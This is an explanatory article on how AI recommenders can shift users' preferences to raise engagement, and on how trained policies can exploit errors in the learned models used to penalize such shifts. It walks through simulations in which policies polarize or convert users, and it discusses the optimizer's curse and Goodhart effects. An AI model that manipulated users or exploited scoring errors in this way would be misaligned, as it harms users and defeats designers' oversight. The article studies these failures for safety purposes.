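# How AI policies exploit errors in learned models of human preference change

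## How AI systems change preferences, and why designers model the change

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, news articles, songs or products, to show each user. Its choices affect what people click on and can also change what they like over time. Chatbots and other AI systems that interact repeatedly with the same person can change preferences too. Some researchers propose to limit this by training a second program, a preference-dynamics model, to predict how a person's preferences will change as they use the system. The designer then lowers the system's score for the changes that the model predicts. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and errors in the model can give a high score to behaviour that would change real people in ways the designer meant to prevent.

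### A recommender and its users

At each step a recommender shows a user a short list of items, and the user picks one. The policy is the rule that turns the history so far (every list shown, every choice made) into the next list. The reward is a number that scores each step, and in a recommender it usually measures engagement, such as a click, a like or time spent watching. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that try out actions, record the rewards that follow, and adjust the policy to raise the total reward over many steps. The horizon is the number of steps in that total, and a policy optimized only for its next step is called myopic.

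In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, which they combine with an item's features to calculate how much the user values it. Nobody observes these numbers, so the designer has to infer them from the choices the platform records, using an assumption about how people choose.

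A simulated user is a program that takes a person's place. It receives a list of items and returns a choice. To model preference change, it must also update its preferences after each step. Researchers use simulated users because testing a possibly manipulative policy on real people raises ethical problems.

Now suppose the designer rewards the recommender for engagement over the next year. A policy can earn more clicks by learning what the user likes or by changing the user's tastes to ones that are easier to serve, and the reward is for clicks either way. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are easier to serve than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Ordinary engagement metrics would not detect the change, because a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences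 would still score well as long as the user kept clicking.

A system can change users' preferences without intending anything, because training keeps behaviour that raised the total reward, and that behaviour may include changing the user.

### The conspiracy example

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive with one user, Bob, and two actions. Bob starts with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI system can either expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it.

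A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. That single function can't capture how Bob's preferences change. The 2024 paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state of the person. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how someone judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs, and emotions. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state, and therefore which reward function applies.

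Bob has two such functions. A step of conspiracy content scores −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his changed ones. If we take the values from a second, mathematically identical example in the paper, doing nothing scores +10 under his original preferences and −100 under his changed ones.

To define what the system should maximize, someone has to choose which version of Bob scores each step. Training a recommender on clicks settles this by default, because the user scores each step according to his cognitive state when he clicks. This gives the following totals.

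| Horizon in steps | Influence Bob at every step | Never influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

For a horizon of *H* steps, constant influence earns 100(*H* − 2) and inaction earns 10*H*, so influence earns more whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Bob objects only once, which subtracts 100 from the total, because the influence then changes his original preferences.

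The ten-step run can also be scored using one set of Bob's preferences for every step. By his original preferences, constant influence is worth −1,000 and inaction +100. By his changed preferences, constant influence is worth +1,000 and inaction −1,000. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The figure of 800 in the table came from scoring one step by his original preferences and nine by his changed ones.

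The same paper proves the result more generally, for cases with two reward functions, no randomness, and no way back once the person has changed. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. Any fixed initial loss of reward stops mattering because its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

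One objection is that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is the best outcome because it produces more total satisfaction. The paper's reply is that this assumes satisfaction adds up over time and that a score of 100 means the same from the original Bob as from the changed one. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Another objection is that if conversion were truly terrible, the original Bob's score of −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens, until influencing him no longer raised the total. But the changed Bob could inflate his scores in response, and the escalation would never end. These replies seem sound, but they show only that a higher total isn't necessarily a better outcome. They don't show that the influence is wrong.

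In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want nudges. Once energized, she is glad of them and would want them even for times when she is tired. This example is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would consider the nudge kind. No formula based only on the reward functions and the effects of actions can therefore distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the designer has to supply that judgement.

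### An early simulation

Bob's case is a calculation that involves no learning. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used a small simulation, which they first circulated in 2021, to test whether an ordinary training algorithm would find such a policy unaided.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one for each kind of source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of each of the other kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans then added one rule, under which an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. They trained the recommender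 on five such users with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The algorithm received only the record of recommendations and clicks, not the probabilities or the rule.

For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, the trained policy recommended centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it switched mainly to right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. Those recommendations made them more partisan, and in the second half the policy recommended left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. The policy followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right reversed. The rule for preference change did not affect the centrist user, who got recommendations that matched his initial tastes. The pattern also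 held for simulated users who were not used in training.

A crude alternative policy, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one with the best click rate, earned a similar total. Polarizing people therefore gained the system little, but repeated training runs still converged on it.

This is early evidence from a hand-written user model. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they acknowledge that they simplified it heavily. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best available policy, so the result mostly shows which policy is best in this small simulated world. It supports the conclusion that if users polarize in this way, a capable learning algorithm will learn to use this effect, but the simulation can't show how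 far real users do polarize this way.

There is less evidence from real people. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment with three music recommenders that were right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The recommendations changed which songs people preferred, particularly when people trusted the system, though a shift in song preferences is a much smaller change than Bob's.

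Researchers have not proven that training causes AI systems on live platforms to change users' preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a video recommender in which one change to the reinforcement-learning method raised watch time by 0.85 percent. The original study did not establish whether any of this gain came from earlier recommendations changing users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

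People also react to being steered. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting too far, and cites surveys in which real users reported such strategic habits. Predicting how preferences will change therefore requires predicting these reactions too.

### Why designers model the change

A designer could avoid predicting preference change by scoring every step with the preferences the user had at the start. This would protect Bob's initial preferences, but it would also keep a user who arrived as a conspiracy theorist that way, even if he later wanted to change. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe an everyday version of the problem, in which someone develops an interest in politics on their own but a system relying on an outdated picture of their tastes keeps showing them almost no political content.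 People's preferences change even without a recommender's influence, and a designer who wants to allow for that needs to estimate how they would have changed anyway.

The definition of influence creates the same need. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it makes their cognitive states develop differently than they would have under a policy that does nothing. An incentive to influence exists when every optimal policy does this. Both definitions compare two futures, but only one of them can be observed for any given user.

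A company can measure how a new policy affects people's preferences by releasing it, but by then the policy has already changed the people in the trial. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2022 that designers should estimate the effect before deployment. Earlier simulations, such as Kasirzadeh and Evans's, relied on rules of preference change that researchers wrote by hand. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the rules from records of past interactions, then running a candidate policy against the learned model to predict how it would change people's preferences.

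Designers have responded to the incentive in several ways. They can penalize the policy for the preference change that a learned model predicts. They can draw a causal diagram of how actions lead to reward, and train the policy so that it has no incentive to gain reward by changing preferences. Or they can shorten the horizon over which reward is summed, so that reward that influence produces only after many steps isn't counted.

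Of these, the penalty depends most directly on the model's accuracy. A shorter horizon requires no prediction of how preferences will change, and the causal approach depends primarily on a correct causal diagram. The penalty makes the model's predictions part of the score, so an error in them can change which of the many policies compared during training scores highest. Some error is certain, because the model learned from people's responses to older policies and now has to predict their responses to a new one.

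## The penalty computed from a learned model of preference change

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues turned the idea of such a penalty into a complete method. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, so their results also show how accurate the learned model's predictions were.

### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform's log contains the lists of items that each user saw, which researchers call slates, and the item the user picked from each slate. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from these records with a choice model, which is their assumption about how people choose. They use the conditional logit, a standard model in economics. The probability that a user picks item *x* is proportional to

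(share of *x* in the slate) × e^(*β* *u·x*)

Here *u* stands for the user's preferences and *u·x* for the item's value to that user. The number *β* sets how consistently the user picks the item they value most. If *β* is zero, preferences don't affect the choice, and if it is large, the user nearly always picks the item they value most.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then takes in the history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice model uses this distribution to compute the probability that the user will pick each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network so that the item the user picked gets a higher probability. The network therefore learns to output whatever preferences would explain the recorded choices if the choice model were correct.

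Errors can first enter through the choice model. If people often click on things out of curiosity and regret it, a model that treats every click as evidence of value will infer a taste they don't have. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network one with incorrect values of *β*. The network's estimates of preferences remained close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in *β* made them worse. The incorrect choice model also predicted users' choices less accurately, which a real platform could detect because it records choices.

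That check can miss errors, because two different distributions over preferences can imply the same choices. In the experiment, assuming a general shape for the distribution was enough to recover good estimates, but real preferences may not fit that assumption.

Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Existing algorithms can jointly learn how a hidden quantity changes and how it produces observations, but only if the changes follow a linear rule and the number of hidden variables is known. Neither condition is realistic for people. Earlier simulations used hand-written rules, which assumed far more.

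### Simulating a policy before anyone uses it

To predict how a new policy would affect a user, the method extends the user's history with imaginary steps:

1. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy produces a slate from the same history.
3. The choice model gives a probability for each item, and the program draws one item at random according to these probabilities.
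4. The program adds the slate and the imaginary choice to the history and starts again.

Repeating the whole procedure many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step. Researchers can also train a new policy on the same simulated users.

The learned dynamics are another source of error, because the new policy may produce histories unlike any in the log. Each simulated choice also becomes an input to the next prediction, so an early mistake can affect all later predictions. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different policies would help the network generalize.

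The penalty also requires an estimate of what the user's preferences would have been by now under a safe policy. The method uses two further networks, one that infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices and a second that predicts how those preferences would have developed under the safe policy. Since the log contains no alternative histories, the second network trains by reconstructing each user's real history from the estimated initial preferences.

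This counterfactual baseline can be wrong even if the choice model is right. A person's response to recommendations depends on more than their preferences. For example, it also depends on what they expect the system to show them next. The backward network recovers only the preferences. The logs also come from people whom earlier policies had already influenced.

Carroll and colleagues used a shortcut instead of this full procedure to estimate the baseline for their experiment. Because their safe policy showed the same even mixture of content at every step, they could train the model to output the expected preferences for the whole user base directly, without simulating individual choices. This shortcut would not work for a safe policy that responded to each user.

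### Which changes count as safe

Since no formula can pick out the harmful changes, Carroll and colleagues ask the designer for a short list of changes they would tolerate, called safe shifts. The method penalizes a policy according to how far its effects depart from these shifts. It will also penalize good changes that the designer left off the list, a drawback that Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution.

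They propose two safe shifts. The first is no change at all, so the user's initial preferences serve as the standard throughout. They call this proposal very crude. The second is the natural shift, which is how preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Ideally, they would base it on a user who could see and process all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

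A random recommender has no objective, but it still determines what people see. Someone who watched random videos for a year would probably end up with different tastes than they would have had without the platform. The natural shift is therefore an approximation even if the model predicts it perfectly.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises a different objection. Users often consent to a recommender changing what they like, so preventing such changes can go against their wishes. The paper proposes that systems learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might use a music service to learn to enjoy jazz. Under both of Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts, a service that succeeded would usually incur a penalty. The designer could add "learning to like jazz" to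 the list for that user, but would first need to find out that the user wanted it.

### Deriving the penalized objective

The method calculates the penalty from the items the user picks. Let *E* be the total value of those items according to the user's preferences when picking them, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement. Let *I* be the value of the same items according to the user's initial preferences, and *N* their value according to the preferences the user would have had under the natural shift. The two distances are *E* − *I* and *E* − *N*. These distances are large when the user likes the items they pick but would not have liked them with their initial or natural preferences.

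The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights *a* and *b* that the designer chooses:

*E* − *a*(*E* − *I*) − *b*(*E* − *N*)

Collecting the terms gives

(1 − *a* − *b*)*E* + *aI* + *bN*

The penalized objective is therefore a weighted sum of three engagement scores for the same items. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, dividing the objective by 1 − *a* − *b* leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives the form in the paper, *E* plus multiples of *I* and *N*. Carroll and colleagues weight the three scores equally in their experiments, which corresponds to *a* = *b* = 1/3. If *a* + *b* equaled 1, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective, and if it exceeded 1, the policy would score lower for showing users things they currently like.

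The paper's training pseudocode adds the distance, which would reward the policy for moving users away from the safe shifts. This looks like a misprint, since the main objective subtracts the distance and the experimental results are consistent with subtracting it.

The experiment represents a user's preferences and each item as angles on a circle. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° under random recommendations. The table compares one step with the user's preferences still at 130° to one step after a recommender has moved them to 270°. In both cases the user picks an item that exactly matches their current preferences.

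| Current preferences and item picked | *E* | *I* | *N* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |

Engagement is the same in both rows, so training a policy on engagement alone favours neither outcome. The other two scores strongly favour leaving the user at 130°.

"Distance" is a loose name for this measure, because it depends on the items as well as the preferences. If the user at 270° picked an item at 355°, that item would be worth 0.09 both to them and to someone at 80°. The distance from the natural shift would then be zero, even though the two sets of preferences are almost opposite.

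The objective also rewards serving what the user's initial or natural self would have liked, and doing so can change the user's preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues gave an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek most wants to be a poet but does nothing about it, and if he became one he would come to dislike the life. Without outside influence, he would keep his ambition. A system that scores its actions by Derek's natural preferences would therefore push him into poetry, and so into preferences he would never have developed by himself. The penalized objective also includes Derek's current preferences, so his unhappiness would count against the system, but only in one of three scores.

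The 2024 paper also objects that using natural shifts as the standard gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. A stricter rule would require preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this rule.

A live recommender can't observe *E*, *I* or *N*. Even *E* is calculated from the user's preferences, not from a count of clicks. All three scores therefore depend on the learned model, so an error in it can affect the engagement term as well as the penalty.

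### The simulated users

For the experiment, Carroll and colleagues spread content evenly around the circle, which they divided into 36 ten-degree bins. A slate is a mixture of content, which might be concentrated around 60°, for example. Users start with preferences near 130°. At each step, they expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the current one, and they tend to move towards preferences that such slates would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

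They also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others, with *β* reaching a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate contains equal amounts of a perfectly matching item and its opposite, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick the match, and a user at 270° is nearly 3,000 times as likely. The recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users toward 270°.

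The log contained 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, of which 7,500 were used to train the models and the rest to test them. In half of the histories, the recommender picked a slate at random at every step, from 72 types that differed in which content they favoured and how narrowly. In the other half, it showed an even mixture of all content 80 percent of the time and otherwise picked a random slate type. The random recommender also shows an even mixture, so this half of the log closely resembled the natural baseline that the model later had to predict. Carroll and colleagues chose this design to represent a platform that had already used something similar to its safe policy.

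The model predicted users' next preferences about as well as exact calculations using the true rules of change. It also reproduced the average natural shift across 1,000 users well, although no policy in the log was identical to the random recommender. Its estimates of individual users' counterfactual preferences were somewhat less good. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was likely because the estimate of the user's starting point was only approximate and because the model had to predict the effects of a policy it had not trained on.

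They then trained recommenders with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each recommender chose among six slate types.

### Results with the true rules of change

Carroll and colleagues first removed model error by training policies directly on the simulated users and calculating the penalty from the true rules of preference change. The table gives each policy's average total over 1,000 histories.

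| Policy | Current preferences (*E*) | Initial preferences (*I*) | Natural preferences (*N*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got the most engagement but scored worst when judged by users' initial and natural preferences. It concentrated users' preferences in one region of the circle, far from where they began. The myopic policy had a similar but weaker effect, so shortening the horizon reduced the change in preferences but did not eliminate it.

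The penalty raised the long-horizon policy's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized policy was trained to maximize this sum, so the increase shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The paper's plots of users' preferences are more informative, and show that preferences stayed closer to the initial and natural ones under the penalized policy.

Engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company that earns its revenue from engagement would probably disagree. The penalized policy also served items that suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). A designer could give current tastes more influence by reducing the weights on the penalty, but this would weaken the protection against manipulation.

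### Results with the learned model

A real platform would have to train the policy in the learned model. Carroll and colleagues also did this, then ran the resulting policies on the true simulated users. The penalized policy scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 scored by the policy trained on the true users. The unpenalized policy scored 3.36. In this test, a penalty calculated from an imperfect model still produced most of the intended benefit.

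They also scored all four long-horizon policies using the learned model, as a platform would have to do before deployment. The table compares those estimates with the true scores. The last three columns divide the error among the three parts of the sum, and a positive number means the model's estimate was too high. The published parts don't always add up exactly to the published sums.

| Policy and where it trained | True sum | Estimated sum | Error | Error in *E* | Error in *I* | Error in *N* |
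|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 | −1.91 | +1.36 | +3.14 |
| No penalty, learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 | +0.09 | +0.44 | +3.31 |
| Penalty, true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 | +0.14 | −0.64 | −0.69 |
| Penalty, learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 | +0.30 | −0.67 | −0.02 |

The errors are largest for the two unpenalized policies, which took users furthest from the safe shifts. These errors make both policies look better than they are. For the unpenalized policy that trained in the learned model, the estimate is more than double the true score.

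Most of this error comes from the natural-shift score, which the model overestimated by more than three points for both unpenalized policies. For the policy trained in the learned model, the true value was −1.83 and the estimate was +1.48. Users with their natural preferences would have disliked the items this policy led them to pick, but the model predicted that they would have liked them. The model's estimate of *I* for the same policy was only 0.44 too high. Since *I* and *N* score the same items, the counterfactual baseline is a more likely main cause than the predicted choices. The baseline also gave the weakest results when Carroll and colleagues tested the networks separately.

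The unpenalized policies were not trained on the natural-shift score, so their training did not favour behaviour that produces this error. A penalized policy is trained on that score, so optimization could select behaviour because the model overestimates its score, which would be exploitation. The penalized policy in this experiment showed no visible exploitation, and its true score was slightly higher than the estimate. The errors were also too small to give manipulation the higher score. Even with its overestimated score of 7.17, the unpenalized policy remained about eight points behind.

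The estimated scores, like the true ones, rank both penalized policies above both unpenalized policies, which is the most important comparison. But they reverse the order of the two penalized policies, although Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the ranking. The penalized policy trained on true users had the higher true score (16.05 versus 15.52), while the one trained in the learned model had the higher estimated score (15.15 versus 14.87). These differences are small and may partly reflect chance, because the reported standard errors describe variation between simulated histories, not between training runs. A reversal in this direction is also expected, since training in a model favours policies that score well in that model.

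### From the simulation to real platforms

The experiment was a fairly easy test of the learned model. The six slate types the policy could use resembled types found throughout the log. The policy could combine them into new sequences, but it couldn't show users a kind of content whose effects the model had no chance to learn. The users all started with similar tastes, and their tastes changed by the same rule.

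To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues also gave the policies running estimates of each user's initial, current and natural preferences, which a platform might not be able to provide. According to the paper's appendix, these estimates came from the calculation that uses the true rules of preference change. If the policies trained in the learned model also received the estimates, those policies had better information about users than a real recommender would.

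The log was also unusual because, according to the appendix, the recommender chose its slates without regard to the user's past behavior. Real platforms choose items to suit each user, which makes it harder to determine how the same person would respond to other items.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, illustrate how large the difference can be. They analysed KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video platform that sometimes replaced one video in a feed with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Across the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, the average watch ratio (the time someone spends on a video relative to its length, capped at 1) was 0.34 for ordinary recommendations and 0.13 for random ones. Within each content category, differences in how often each video appeared accounted on average for about a quarter of the gap. The rest arose because the same videos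 had higher watch ratios when the ordinary system recommended them. A likely explanation is that this system shows a video mainly to people who will like it.

A model trained only on ordinary recommendations could therefore badly mispredict how people respond to random ones, and the natural-shift baseline depends on those responses. Random insertions provide useful data, but the platform inserted them one at a time into personalized feeds, so they show how people react to a single random video, not how their tastes would change if every video they saw were random.

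Carroll and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They set up the experiment so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from manipulation, which may not be true on every platform. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for example through people's beliefs about the world, and think that learning these changes might take a much larger and more varied dataset. Their simulated users must pick something from every slate, although adding a "none of these" option would fix that. They also define preferences by what someone would choose at that moment, which can miss what the person wants in the long term.

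*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Someone may want to keep watching videos tonight and also want to be a person who reads more. A model that learns from clicks will mostly detect the immediate want, so a penalty based on that model could miss a slow change in the person's commitments or values. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers monitor and limit how AI systems influence preferences over time, but they present a conceptual framework and do not test it with users.

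No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the full 2022 method to real users, but some recent work covers parts of the problem. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures how Amazon reviewers' habits drift between periods, for example in the product categories they review, and compares the accuracy of different recommenders for people with more or less drift. These measures compare a person only with their own past, so they can't separate natural change from change caused by recommendations.

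*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) checks counterfactual predictions against experiments at Netflix that gave some titles extra prominence. Its two methods for predicting how often Netflix would recommend those titles explained 62 and 73 percent of the variation in how often it did. The researchers could check these predictions because Netflix can count its own recommendations, but there is no such record of users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could instead check whether the model correctly predicts users' behaviour, but a model can do that and still be wrong about the preferences that determine the penalty.

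## What it means for a policy to exploit a model's error

A policy exploits an error in a preference-dynamics model when training selects a behaviour because the model is wrong about how that behaviour affects users' preferences. Every such model will be wrong about some users, but most of its mistakes will have nothing to do with the policy the designer later trains.

A policy's value gap is its score under the learned model minus the score it would get from the true preferences of real users. A positive gap means that the model overestimates the policy. A policy exploits the model when its gap is positive and optimization favoured its behaviour because of that overestimate.

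A video service might penalize its recommender for preference change predicted by a learned model. The trained policy might then play long runs of angry political clips late at night. The model predicts that viewers' tastes will stay the same, but the viewers grow steadily more hostile to people they disagree with. In principle, the designer could check for exploitation by correcting the model's predictions about these clips and training again. If the new policy drops the clips, training had selected them because of the error.

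### Problems that resemble exploitation

A model can overestimate the value of a policy that never trained against it, which is ordinary inaccuracy. The largest value gap in the 2022 experiment was mostly ordinary inaccuracy, because the policy with that gap trained without the penalty. A designer can look for this kind of error by testing the model on policies chosen without using it. Exploitation appears as an additional gap in policies that trained against the model.

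A badly chosen penalty does harm even if the model is perfect. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to stay close to users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing. A more accurate model would make it better at doing so. To test the penalty separately from the model, they used the true rules of preference change in their first runs.

Tampering means altering the model itself, its inputs or its recorded outputs. (Kasirzadeh and Evans's term "user tampering" refers instead to a recommender changing its users.) A teacher who changes students' grades has tampered with the measure, whereas students who discover that certain wrong answers earn full marks are exploiting it. The distinction is less clear when a platform retrains its model on clicks that the policy has influenced, because the policy then changes the model, but only through users' real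 behavior.

A policy can exploit a model's error without deliberate deception, because exploitation needs only a search that keeps whatever scored well. To deceive deliberately, a system would have to choose its behaviour in order to give someone a false picture, so it would need some representation of what that person will conclude. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines policies optimized against a learned scoring model, treats active manipulation of the score as a separate case. It describes its own models as too weak to do this and calls it plausible that later systems could. Both exploitation and deliberate deception produce a positive value gap, so the gap alone doesn't show which has happened.

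### How much the errors can cost

Let *V* be a policy's true score and *M* its score under the model. Call the policy with the highest true score *b*, for best, and the policy with the highest model score *c*, for chosen. The designer's loss from using the model is *V*(*b*) − *V*(*c*). Adding and subtracting both model scores splits this shortfall into three parts:

*V*(*b*) − *V*(*c*) = [*V*(*b*) − *M*(*b*)] + [*M*(*b*) − *M*(*c*)] + [*M*(*c*) − *V*(*c*)]

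The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher model score than *c*. Dropping it gives the bound:

*V*(*b*) − *V*(*c*) ≤ [*V*(*b*) − *M*(*b*)] + [*M*(*c*) − *V*(*c*)]

The shortfall is therefore at most the model's underestimate of the best policy plus its overestimate of the chosen policy, which is the chosen policy's value gap. If training stops before it finds the highest-scoring policy, the middle bracket can be positive, and the bound grows by the difference between the highest score and the chosen policy's score.

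Suppose a recommender that leaves people's tastes alone has a true score of 10 and a model score of 9, while the angry-clips policy has a true score of 2 and a model score of 12. Training picks the angry-clips policy, whose true score is 8 lower. The model underestimated the first policy by 1 and overestimated the second by 10, so the bound on the shortfall is 11. The 2022 experiment gives a milder case. If its penalized policy trained on the true users counts as the best available, the penalized policy trained in the learned model fell short by 0.53. The model underestimated the first by 1.18 and the second by 0.37, which gives a bound of 1.18 − 0.37 = 0.81. Because the model didn't overestimate the policy it trained, none of the loss came from exploitation.

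*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general version for any choice that relies on an imperfect score. The paper applies it to policies trained from a fixed set of records, as when a platform has only its logs. This version is tight, meaning that in some cases the loss equals the bound.

They also point out that the underestimate has to be small for only one reasonably good policy, which a designer can usually arrange by collecting plenty of data from a policy known to be safe. But training might select any policy, so a guarantee given before training requires that the model not overestimate any policy by much.

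### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0. The model's estimate of each policy's value has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, so a test on randomly chosen policies would show no bias. The designer then deploys the policy with the highest estimate.

The expected value of the largest of *n* independent standard normal draws is *n* times the integral of *x*Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1)φ(*x*), where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a draw below *x*. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to compute it numerically. For 100 policies, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, although that policy's true value is still 0.

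| Number of policies compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. In the notation above, *M*(*c*) − *V*(*c*) is at least *M*(*c*) − *V*(*b*), because *b* has the highest true value, which is at least *M*(*b*) − *V*(*b*), because *c* has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, *M*(*b*) − *V*(*b*) averages zero, so the average value gap of the chosen policy can't be negative.

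The designer in this example is disappointed but loses nothing, since all 100 policies were equally good. The error does harm if the 100 policies each have a true value of −1 and the designer can also choose a safe policy with a true value of 0, which the platform has used for so long that its estimate is exact. A bad policy will then have the highest estimate whenever at least one of the 100 errors exceeds 1. The chance that none does is about 3 in 100 million, so the designer will almost certainly deploy a bad policy despite knowing the safe one's exact value.

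Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble this second example. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and collecting enough data to accurately estimate the value of more than a few is too expensive. They cite several earlier studies of standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks that found widespread overestimation, usually accompanied by poor performance.

Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the effect, though. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and too high on average. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time and right on average. Policies scored by one preference-dynamics model share many errors. A model that underestimates how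 easily everyone's tastes change will overrate all policies to some extent, but only differences in how much it overrates them affect the choice.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis offers a statistical correction. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later both use it. The method pulls each noisy estimate towards what is typical for its group. If all the estimates are equally noisy, it lowers the winner's score without changing which policy wins. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, as in the example with the well-known safe policy. Ben-Haim notes that the probability distributions are difficult to obtain. A designer would need to know how the true values of untried policies are spread, and logs from past policies provide little information about that.

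### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The optimizer's curse is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four kinds. In each, someone has a goal but optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Here the goal is the score with real users, and the proxy is the score under the learned model.

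A regressional effect occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, as with the 100 policies. Two music recommenders might change people's tastes equally, but the logged users who received playlists like the first one's happened to change less than usual. The model then rates the first recommender as safer, and training favours it even though it is no safer than the second.

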